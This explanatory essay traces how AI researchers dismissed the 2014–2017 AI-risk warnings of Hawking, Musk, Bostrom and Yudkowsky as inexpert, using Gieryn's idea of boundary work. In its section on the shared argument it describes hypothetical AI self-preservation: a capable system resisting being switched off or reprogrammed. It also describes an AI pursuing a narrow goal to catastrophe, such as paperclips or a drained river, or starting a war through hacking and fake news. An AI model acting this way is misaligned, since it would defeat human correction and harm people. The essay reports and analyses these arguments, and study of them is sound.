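# How AI researchers dismissed risk warnings from philosophers and tech celebrities as inexpert, 2014–2017

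## The warnings and the people who gave them

Between 2014 and 2017 several prominent people, most of them from outside artificial intelligence (AI) research, warned that advanced AI could end human life or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The best known were the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher. Many people who built or researched AI systems for a living replied that the four did not work in AI and were in no position to judge it. Some critics went further and called the worry a religion for clever people. The dispute was about whose opinion should count as well as how dangerous AI might become.

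Bostrom had supplied much of the vocabulary a decade earlier. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. A conventional world war would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from both. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, since it was good at only one game. Nor does a corporation, which can do things that no individual can but is too loosely joined to count as a single intellect.

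### From a film review to the governors

The first of the 2014 warnings was an article by four scientists in The Independent, a British newspaper, under a headline beginning *Stephen Hawking*. They used the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British press coverage, dates the article to 1 May. Hawking's co-authors were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, also at MIT; and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley.

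Although the headline named only Hawking, one of the first signatories, Russell, was clearly an AI practitioner. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook of the field.

The four thought that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and that success in creating it would be the biggest event in human history. But they worried about autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval after that. They argued that the effect of AI depends on who controls it in the short run, and on whether anyone can control it in the long run. They complained that hardly anyone was working on these problems outside four small non-profit institutes, which they listed. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the first institute listed, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). A sceptic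 could take the listing as advertising, but their board membership is also evidence that they had not picked up the subject from the film.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared that July. He argued that once human-level AI existed, a superintelligent system would probably follow surprisingly quickly and would be very hard to control. He did not claim to know whether human-level AI would take years or centuries. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter-length portrait of Bostrom and his institute, the book had begun as a single chapter of a work on catastrophic risks. *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

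Musk also admired the book. On 2 August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, at an MIT conference marking the centenary of its aeronautics department, an audience member asked him about AI. In the exchange, reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. He then made his most famous remark about AI, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," and described the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong.

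The cautious half of the answer was not widely repeated. Within three days, Kedmey (2014) appeared under the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Three years later, as Nerlich's survey shows, a Financial Times columnist was still using the image, in a joke about how well the demon could play Go. Someone who read only the headlines would have seen an image from horror fiction, but not the reasoning behind the warnings.

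By 2015 British newspapers were also quoting a starker warning from Hawking that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In December 2015 Musk and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit research project, with $1 billion in promised funding.

The last of the main warnings came on 15 July 2017, when Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", in a way that car accidents, plane crashes and bad food were not. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'* (Morris, 2017) records his case for regulation, which was more specific than his earlier remark about the demon. Musk argued that governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong, which would be too late for AI. He also argued that shareholders would ask a company that slowed down on its own why a competitor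 was moving faster, so only a regulator could make all the companies pause together. He added that an AI could cause a disaster without robots. If its goal was to raise the value of defence investments, it might use hacking and fake news to start a war.

Some of the governors questioned whether it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Musk replied that the government should first get "insight" into the current state of research, according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). He added that once people understood it, they would be extremely afraid, "as they should be".

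### The argument they shared

The images were based on one argument, that a very capable system with the wrong goal could do enormous harm without malice. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) derived this argument from two claims.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these and have no aim except to count grains of sand. A natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being who grasped them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

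The other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A system can do more towards its goal if it continues to exist, and it is more likely to achieve that goal if its owners don't replace it with another. So a capable machine would have reason to resist being switched off or reprogrammed, even if nobody had designed it to value its own survival.

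The two ideas together lead to Bostrom's best-known example, from the 2003 paper, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories. Hawking gave a more everyday version in October 2015 while answering questions on Reddit, in answers reprinted by Tegmark (2015) in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote. He gave the example of someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and has nothing against ants, but drowns them if there is an anthill in the valley.

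Russell (2014) made the same point in the terms of his own field in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment posted on the discussion site Edge that November. He describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be terrible for them and still perfect by the system's own measure. For example, a system told to maximise a farm's yield may drain the river if its objective leaves the river out. This is a familiar kind of problem in optimisation, and this version of the warning draws least on science fiction.

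None of this shows that a catastrophe will happen. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom says in a note that it does not cover how easy any of them would be to build. A warning of catastrophe also requires assuming that somebody will build a superintelligent system, that its designers will find the right goal hard to specify, and that the system will become too powerful to correct before they notice the mistake.

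That last step often relies on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician Irving Good proposed in 1965. A machine good enough at designing machines could improve itself, then use the improvement to improve itself again. Yudkowsky stated the condition for this in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. If an improvement of size *δ* makes the system clever enough to find a further improvement of size *kδ*, that one leads to *k*²*δ*, and so on. If *k* stays below 1, the gains shrink and the process dies out. With *k* fixed at one half, for example, all the later improvements together add only as much as the first. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, each gain is bigger than the one before and the system improves rapidly.

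Yudkowsky told Horgan that there are conceivable worlds in which his institute's work comes to nothing. There might be no intelligence explosion, the methods that control weak systems might keep working for strong ones, or any sufficiently advanced AI might turn out to be nice. He thought we probably do not live in such a world, and he treated the question as a factual one about algorithms. A critic could reasonably think that we do, and the disagreement would then be about computer science.

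Hawking and Yudkowsky argued that safety research should start early because working out how to make a superintelligent system safe might take decades. This argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Hawking told his questioners to distrust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetimes, and Yudkowsky said that nobody could know whether it was near or far.

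They disagreed about remedies. Musk wanted regulators. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from CSER, the Cambridge centre Russell advised, reports that he thought regulating basic research would be misguided and that the field should change its aim from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. Yudkowsky doubted any law that could reasonably pass would delay AI for long. Bostrom had concluded in 2003 that the safest course was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help against other existential risks.

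### Training and position

Hawking was a theoretical physicist and director of research at Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, and had won a major prize for his work on quantum gravity. He did no AI research and did not claim to. He was involved in the subject as an adviser, serving on the boards of advisers at the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In his Reddit answers, he credited the point about survival and resources to Steve Omohundro, who had published on the "drives" of advanced AI systems in 2008.

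Musk ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He invested in AI before he publicly criticized it, joining Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in putting $40 million into Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain. He said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. He also gave money to Bostrom's institute, a donation Ough describes as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. When he addressed the governors, he based his authority on what he had seen: "I have access to the very most cutting edge AI." He was claiming to be well informed, as an owner or investor may well be, rather than to know how to build AI.

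Bostrom had trained in technical subjects as well as philosophy. His first degree, at Gothenburg, covered philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and AI, and he then took postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. By 2003 he held a postdoctoral post in Oxford's philosophy faculty, and from 2005 he led the Future of Humanity Institute there, with seed money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. He had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve the human body and radically lengthen life, so his interest in superintelligence began among people who had high hopes for it.

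Yudkowsky came out of the same circles. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private non-profit in Berkeley, in 2001, according to his Edge profile, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*. He never went to college. Ough writes that he quit high school to teach himself, but according to Encyclopedia.pub he never attended high school. He calls himself a decision theorist, and MIRI's biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, credits him with work in mathematical logic that shaped the institute's research programme. Academics knew of him despite his lack of credentials. He wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI with Bostrom for a Cambridge handbook, and Russell and Norvig discuss his views on safety in their textbook.

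### What AI could do, and the memory of AI winters

The AI systems of 2014 gave little sign of what came later. To show how fast AI was moving, Hawking and his co-authors cited self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the voice assistants on people's phones. By October 2017 the London company DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go from the rules alone, which was remarkable but limited to one game. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write about almost any subject and, as Nerlich observes, let anyone who wanted to play with AI do so. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and passed a simulated US bar exam, and its successors have gone well beyond that.

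Practitioners in 2014 had a further reason to dislike dramatic talk. Their field had been through "AI winters", periods when systems fell short of what their promoters had promised and funding collapsed. The two best known began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and Ough writes that the field was still recovering in the early 2010s. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the essay Russell's comment replied to, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complains that inflated ideas about AI lead to periodic disappointments, which damage careers and start-ups more or less at random, depending on who happens to be around at the time.

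Lanier thought the algorithms were interesting and useful, but he objected to the story people told about them. He pointed out that machine translation looked like the work of a freestanding artificial mind but relied on new examples every day from millions of human translators. To someone who saw the technology that way, a warning about superintelligence was hard to distinguish from an advertisement for it, since both credited AI with powers it did not have. Those giving the warnings could answer that they meant future systems, as Hawking did when a recent AI graduate asked him. But funders who had come to expect superintelligence might still be disappointed by a voice assistant, and practitioners would then lose their grants.

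## What boundary work is

A profession that can lose its grants because of other people's promises has a reason to tell the public who belongs to it. Sociologists call this boundary work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, defined it as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to draw a social boundary that marks some other activity as "non-science". The characteristics may concern who scientists are, how they work, what they know, what they value or how they organise themselves.

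Gieryn wrote mainly about scientists, but he thought that physicians, artists and craftsmen also do boundary work, and that scientists in one discipline do it to those in another. In this wider sense, boundary work is any public effort by members of a profession to distinguish their knowledge from that of outsiders, to gain or keep authority, resources or independence.

He compares it to the use of a foil in fiction. Readers get to know Sherlock Holmes partly through the contrast with Watson, and the public learns what science is partly through contrasts with things that are not science. If that is right, we would expect scientists to describe science differently when the foil changes. The first of his three cases is about a man who did this.

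### Tyndall, the clergy and the engineers

John Tyndall succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London, where his job was to lecture on the progress of science. British scientists then had few posts and poor laboratories. His friend Thomas Huxley complained in 1874 that no amount of skill in biology was sure to earn a person "bread and cheese". Tyndall wanted public money for science and a place for it in education, and he found both the church and the engineers to be obstacles.

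The church had great influence over schools and universities, and it claimed some credit for events in nature. The government would ask it to call national days of prayer against cattle plague or cholera, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the prayers said for him. Tyndall encouraged a proposal to have the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and then compare death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. In such arguments, Tyndall described science as empirical and useful. He said that scientists check their theories against observed facts and that their discoveries improve people's lives, whereas religion offers poetry and comfort.

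Engineers were also a problem, because many Britons believed that self-taught craftsmen had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science. If so, there was little reason to fund science. Tyndall also had a personal quarrel with engineers. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866 until he resigned in protest in 1882, and the board followed its engineers' advice instead of his.

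Tyndall described science as theoretical when he contrasted it with engineering. He told a Glasgow audience in 1876 that brewers knew from long experience how to make good beer but not why their methods worked, so they could not explain why a batch went sour. He also said that scientists seek truth while mechanics seek profit, and that science, like Homer's *Iliad*, needs no practical justification.

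So Tyndall praised science for its usefulness when he was arguing with clergymen and for rising above usefulness when he was arguing with engineers. Gieryn gives two reasons why it helped to present science as pure. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that the state need not pay for research because industrialists would recover the cost from their profits. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the governing class, were also more likely to make room for a training of the mind than for a way of making money. By 1914 the state was spending £2 million a year on civil research, and Gieryn thinks that Tyndall's campaign helped. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the order of events how much of the money was due to his speeches.

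### The phrenologists of Edinburgh

Phrenologists believed the brain consists of separate organs, each with its own mental faculty, and that a large organ means a strong faculty. They claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Franz Joseph Gall, a Viennese physician, founded the doctrine, and his disciple Johann Spurzheim brought it to Britain. George Combe, an Edinburgh lawyer, became convinced of it after watching Spurzheim debate the anatomist John Gordon in 1816 (Kaufman and Blomfield, *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society*, 2002). Four years later Combe helped found the Edinburgh Phrenological Society.

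The anatomists of Edinburgh's medical school rejected phrenology. In Gieryn's account, the two camps disagreed about what science is as well as about the brain. Combe thought that phrenology could settle religious and political questions. The anatomists, who wanted to avoid conflict with the church, took this as a sign that he was promoting a cause and could not judge evidence calmly. Combe said that phrenology was as empirical as any other science, while his critics found it too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted it, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

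The phrenologists and anatomists also disagreed about who was fit to judge. In 1818 Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves and decide, but the anatomists held that only people with enough training could evaluate claims about the structure of the brain. In a newspaper letter of 26 January 1828, Hamilton challenged the phrenologists "to produce a single practical anatomist who will consent to stake his reputation" on their propositions. Hawking and Musk faced much the same challenge nearly two centuries later.

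The full exchange, printed that year in Hamilton, Spurzheim and Combe's *Correspondence Relative to Phrenology*, is more complicated than the single line suggests, because Hamilton was not an anatomist. He studied medicine for about a year, moved to law and by 1828 was Edinburgh's professor of universal history, according to the historian van Wyhe in *Hamilton on Phrenology*. Hamilton admitted in the letters that he was "a mere anatomical interloper".

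Hamilton made the most quotable appeal to practitioners but was not one himself, whereas the phrenologist Spurzheim was a doctor. According to the biographical article *Johann Gaspar Spurzheim*, he and Gall had toured Germany dissecting animal brains to demonstrate their research. Spurzheim wrote that he had studied the brain for 27 years, and he reminded Hamilton of the Latin proverb that a cobbler should stick to his last. In doing so, he also drew a boundary between experts and outsiders, and counted himself among the experts.

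The two men never agreed on who should judge their dispute. Spurzheim wanted a public debate, but Hamilton wanted expert umpires and refused to argue about anatomical measurements in front of "a tumultuary flock of men and women" who had probably never handled a skull. Spurzheim, fairly worried about biased judges, asked whether William Harvey should have let the doctors who denied his discovery of the circulation of the blood rule on it. Hamilton answered that he had offered to let Spurzheim choose the umpires, and that the comparison would hold only if Harvey had turned down such an offer.

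The phrenologists failed to get most of what they wanted from learned institutions. The Edinburgh School of Arts would not let them use its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their work, and Combe failed to get a phrenological section into the British Association for the Advancement of Science. In 1836 he applied for the university's chair of logic and lost to Hamilton. Van Wyhe interprets Hamilton's attacks as a way to advance himself and adds that "perhaps it worked".

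### The National Academy and the Soviet Union

The last case is about scientists who already had authority and money and wanted to keep the government from controlling their work. By 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using openly published American research to build up its forces. That August the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel of members from science, industry and government to study the problem.

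In Gieryn's reading of the report, the panel protected university science by separating the production of knowledge from its use. The panel argued that university scientists pursue knowledge for its own sake and publish theory and data about nature, not instructions for building hardware. It said the Soviets were getting their technology through legal equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, so controls on scientists would do little good and would slow American research.

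But the panel also wanted more money for universities. In arguing for it, the panel reminded legislators that America's technological lead rested on a scientific foundation, and said that the distinction between basic and applied research was becoming less relevant in many fields. Gieryn grants that this is no contradiction, since basic knowledge can lead to products over time. He is interested in how the panel made the distinction clear when resisting controls and blurred it when asking for funds.

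His reading is slightly oversimplified. He quotes the main recommendation, that no restrictions should apply to "any area of university research", but omits what follows. The executive summary of the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) adds "be it basic or applied" and then makes an exception for technology that meets four conditions. The technology must be developing fast, with a short path from science to application. It must have direct military uses, or both civilian and military uses that involve production techniques. Its transfer must give the Soviets a significant benefit in the near term. Any source other than the United States must be a friendly country with equally secure controls.

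The panel accepted limited restrictions on work that met all four, and it thought the government should consider classifying research that would soon lead to military products. Its proposed policy therefore depended more on how close research was to a weapon than on whether the research was basic. The panel drew the boundary Gieryn describes, but its arguments did not depend entirely on it.

The scientists got much of what they wanted. In 1985 President Reagan cited the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, in a directive that seemed to affirm that fundamental research should stay as unrestricted as possible. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, Harold Relyea wrote in *Silencing Science* that the directive reflected the panel's report only imperfectly.

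### What a profession stands to gain

Gieryn infers three goals from these cases. The first is expansion, in which a profession claims authority over questions that another group has so far answered, as Tyndall did with the clergy and the engineers. The second is monopoly, in which a profession's members use labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur" to exclude rivals who claim to belong to it, as happened to the phrenologists. The third is protecting the profession's autonomy. If outsiders are to blame for any harm that comes from its knowledge, there is less reason to regulate its members. People can pursue more than one goal at once, as the Academy's panel did when it asked for both freedom and funds.

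Gieryn does not think everyone involved was being cynical. His reasons come from an older debate about why professions describe themselves as they do. Sociologists who followed Talcott Parsons explained such descriptions by "strains", arguing that people under conflicting demands adopt ideas that smooth over the conflict. Those who followed Karl Marx and Karl Mannheim explained them by "interests", and saw the ideas as weapons in a struggle for advantage.

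Gieryn uses both strains and interests to explain how scientists describe science. The strains are real. Science is both pure and applied, and anyone may in principle confirm a result that in practice only experts can check. Several descriptions of science are therefore true, and scientists' interests guide which one they present to the public. Tyndall could call science practical on one occasion and above practicality on another without lying. Gieryn says that nobody can accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of "bad faith", and that treating their words as mere cover for self-interest would require assuming a very gullible public and a very cynical profession.

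The weak point in Gieryn's account is the evidence about interests. He infers them largely from how well people's statements served them, but almost any successful argument helps the person who makes it. Tyndall may have stressed testing when he argued with clergymen because their claims about prayer lacked it. Showing that an interest shaped a remark would take further evidence, such as a private letter or a change in what someone said when the interest changed.

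### What boundary work is not

Philosophers have long tried to define what separates science from everything else, which is known as the demarcation problem. Karl Popper's answer was that a theory is scientific only if observations could in principle refute it. Gieryn instead asks where scientists say the boundary lies, and what they gain by saying so. After studying further cases, including cold fusion and organic farming, Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science, and he came to doubt that philosophers would find any. But a reader can accept that boundary work happens and still think Popper was right.

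Ordinary criticism of an argument also differs from boundary work, and the letters of 1828 contain much of it. Much of the dispute was about the frontal sinuses, cavities in the bone of the forehead. Where there is a sinus, the outside of the skull does not follow the shape of the brain beneath it, so nobody can learn about the brain from a bump there. Spurzheim had written that young people and adults have no such cavities, and that they occur only in old age or after chronic insanity. Hamilton answered that adults without them were rare, and that the sinuses often covered more than a third of the phrenologists' 36 organs. Anyone could check who was right by cutting open enough skulls, whatever they thought of either man.

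Hamilton and Combe submitted the question to three medical umpires. The umpires set aside the first batch of skulls because they could not be sure of each person's age and sex or cut the bone open far enough. They decided to attend hospital dissections instead.

Personal attack differs from boundary work. Hamilton told Combe that he had meant to spare him from public exposure in "the ludicrous contortions of your polemical agony". The insult is about how one man argued, and it doesn't assign any kind of knowledge to anatomists or deny it to lawyers.

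Formal licensing also draws a line, but through a rule that somebody has the power to enforce. In April 1827 Combe asked the University of Edinburgh for permission to reply to Hamilton at the end of a lecture there. The university's senate refused because he was not a member, according to the minute printed in *Correspondence Relative to Phrenology*. A law that allows only qualified doctors to prescribe drugs is another such rule. Boundary work is persuasion, which can help create or defend these rules but cannot compel anyone by itself.

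### Recognising it in a quotation

Gieryn offers no test for whether a single remark is boundary work, but his definition suggests one. If an objection to an outsider's argument would be just as strong had a respected member of the profession made the same argument, it is ordinary criticism. If the objection would lose its force, it is boundary work only if it places the outsider outside a group whose members are supposed to be the only ones who know, rather than finding fault with that person's character. The speaker must also be addressing the public, or people who can grant authority, money or freedom, so a private complaint to a colleague does not count.

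Suppose an economist writes in a newspaper that a planned bridge will collapse in high winds, and an engineer replies in a letter to the editor: "He assumes gusts twice as strong as any on record at the site. He has never designed a bridge. Engineers test models in wind tunnels, while economists draw curves. He also loves to see his name in print."

The sentence about gusts is criticism, because an engineer who made the same assumption would also be wrong. The one about seeing his name in print is a personal attack. The comparison between wind tunnels and curves is a clear example of boundary work, because it presents engineers to the newspaper's readers as having a method that economists lack.

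"He has never designed a bridge" is harder to classify. In a reply to a public warning, it implies that only people who design bridges can tell whether one is safe, so it is boundary work, though in a job interview it would only be a fact about one man's career. Many real examples are implicit in this way. If the engineer had added that the economist had no licence and so could not sign the safety certificate, that would have been an appeal to formal licensing.

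It also helps to remove the boundary work and see what remains. In this letter, a serious objection remains, which the economist should answer. If the letter had contained only its second and third sentences, readers would have learned something about the economist but nothing about the bridge. This test doesn't show why the engineer wrote the letter. The engineer could have written the same four sentences to protect the profession's contracts or to prevent a needless panic.

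### Boundary work and truth

A remark can be boundary work and still be true. Economists may in fact be bad judges of bridges, and the bridge may be sound. Gieryn argues that the Academy's report served the interests of scientists, but he leaves it to the public and its legislators to debate whether the advice was good for national security.

The phrenologists are the clearest example, because they were wrong even though the people who excluded them had something to gain. Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi tested phrenology on brain scans of 5,724 people in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (2018). They measured the curvature of each scalp at about 41,000 points and compared it with questionnaire answers and test results that stood in for the mental faculties Gall proposed. They found no statistically significant effects.

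This part of the study is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers used loose stand-ins for mental traits and chose them partly for fun. They used beef consumption, for instance, to represent the instinct for murder. They also compared the shape of the head with the folding of the brain underneath, and found that the folding explained very little of the head's curvature. That result is more damaging to phrenology, since phrenologists could not have read anything from a skull whose shape did not follow the brain's.

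Combe made the opposite mistake. He compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose discoveries the experts of their day had at first denied. But experts reject false theories as well as true ones, so their rejection of his was no evidence that he was right. Despite his talk of practical anatomists, Hamilton saw that phrenology's evidence and reasoning would decide the matter. "We must join issue with it upon the facts and inferences it embraces," he wrote in an account that van Wyhe reprints, and he complained that most opponents of phrenology had not done so.

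Some ideas outside the boundary of science still had value. Parker Jones and colleagues call the phrenologists' idea that different parts of the brain do different things "prescient", and Gieryn notes that physiological psychologists later adopted some of Gall's ideas without accepting Combe as one of their own.

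## What researchers said about Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Several of the researchers who answered the warnings said that the people giving them were unqualified and also mistaken about machines. Separating the two criticisms takes some care, partly because journalists often added the remark about qualifications themselves.

### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, and by 2015 he worked for Baidu, the Chinese search company. That February he told the website Fusion why he was not worried. Siegel (2015) shared the interview on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February in *The case against killer robots*, and the full text is preserved on Splinter under the same title.

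Ng began his answer with "For those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that would "turn evil". The opening words appeal mildly to his credentials, by telling the interviewer what his view was based on. In the answers that Splinter prints, he does not name Hawking or Musk or call anyone unqualified. The interviewer described the two as people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", but a reader could easily think Ng had said it.

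Ng also gave technical reasons. He distinguished intelligence from sentience and consciousness. Computers were becoming more intelligent, he said, but most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to sentience or consciousness. When the interviewer asked about 40 more years of faster computers, Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. As evidence, he said that English-to-Chinese translation systems had processed nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but were still much worse than human translators who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

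That is a good argument that something was missing in 2015, but it doesn't establish how long finding it would take. The point about sentience is weaker, because Bostrom's paperclip machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might be dying of pollution in crowded Martian colonies, but working on that now would not be productive.

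Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars requires no credentials. It depends on two claims, that the danger is very remote and that early work on it would be useless. Ng put the danger hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away but added "I don't know", which weakens the comparison, since everyone is sure that Mars won't be overcrowded in 30 years. He disagreed most directly with Hawking and Yudkowsky about early work, saying he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Other researchers thought they did, and that year some of them applied for grants from a $10 million fund that Musk had pledged for AI safety.

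Andrew Ng was more worried about jobs than about killer robots. He expected smart machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. He made both points again in March 2016 at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco, where he spoke as Baidu's chief scientist. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He granted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about.

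By then the line had spread without the argument about translation. The previous November, Khatchadourian (2015) had quoted a version of it in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, and attributed it only to a "leading researcher".

### Rodney Brooks and the people who "don't work in AI"

Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded Rethink Robotics and iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He had been answering Musk and Hawking for some time. In an early post on Rethink's website, he argued against the fear of a robot clever enough to recognise people as people and want to destroy them. Motherboard summed up his advice as "chill". In June 2016 he explained on the radio why he thought the two men were wrong to fear robots, and the producers of WBUR's *We Hardly Understand Anything* (2016) told their audience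 there was "no better person to talk with".

Brooks gave his best-known reply on July 17, 2017, two days after Musk addressed the governors, at a robotics event that TechCrunch held at MIT. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, he said that none of the people giving such warnings worked in AI. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, told the same audience that people were needlessly stoking fears of a dystopia. Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, also disagreed with Musk.

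Brooks explained his view at more length in an interview with TechCrunch. A Wired blog post, *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, reprinted part of it. Asked about Musk, he named Hawking and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre that Hawking advised. He said these people "don't work in AI themselves", whereas people who work in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product.

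Brooks's objection is boundary work by the test drawn from the bridge letter, because it would not apply if Hawking had been a roboticist and because Brooks was telling the press who is in a position to know. He was right that Hawking and Rees did not work in AI, but his list left out Hawking's co-author Stuart Russell, who did. Whether building AI products teaches a person much about the technology's long-term dangers is a separate question.

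Brooks then gave a reason that didn't depend on anyone's profession. When we see a person do something well, we can usually guess what else they can do. He thought that Musk and others wrongly did the same with machines, seeing DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean and then the Chinese Go champion and concluding that a machine so smart could do almost anything. But AlphaGo couldn't explain the rules of Go to a child, as a person who plays at that level can. Brooks had visited DeepMind three weeks earlier and got the impression that the matches could easily have gone very wrong.

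The interviewer objected that Musk was talking about what AI was going to be, not what it already was. Brooks did not answer that directly. He turned to regulation, arguing that a rule has no purpose unless it changes something in the world now. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked, and suggested talking about self-driving Teslas instead. He said that three times in the previous three weeks, he had followed every road sign near his home and ended up having to choose between waiting for hours and driving the wrong way down a one-way street. He asked whether an autonomous car should be able to make that choice, and whether a 14-year-old passenger should be able to order it to.

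The dilemma is a fair challenge to regulating a technology that does not exist. It works less well against Musk's request that the government first get insight into current research. A rule requiring companies to report on their most advanced systems would have changed their behaviour immediately.

The Wired blogger, like Ng's interviewer, was sharper about credentials, writing that Brooks "actually builds robots unlike the famous guys who fret most in public".

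### Domingos and Giannandrea

On 17 July 2017, Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, tweeted a link about Musk's speech and wrote, "One word: sigh." eTeknix's *Musk* reproduces the tweet and Domingos's comment to Wired that month that many researchers had "tried to educate him and others like him" about the real and imaginary dangers of AI, without noticeable effect.

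The tweet contains neither a credential nor a reason, so it could persuade only readers who already knew of Domingos's standing. The remark to Wired is plainly boundary work, because it presents researchers as teachers and Musk as a pupil who will not learn. It also implies that some dangers are real and others imaginary, but the quotation gives no way to tell which are which.

John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco on 19 September 2017 that he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse" (Fortune, 2017). He complained of hype and called the leap from today's systems to a superhuman intelligence with "all these ethical issues" unwarranted and "borderline irresponsible". In a longer version of the quotation, published by Inverse, he blamed "people who don't understand the technology" for getting very concerned instead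 of looking at the positive effects.

Two outlets reported the same sentence, but only one printed the appeal to credentials. Giannandrea did not say whom he meant, but Musk was the obvious candidate. The Star's *Google's AI boss blasts Musk's scare tactics on machine takeover* (2017) describes researchers at Google and Facebook as irritated by Musk.

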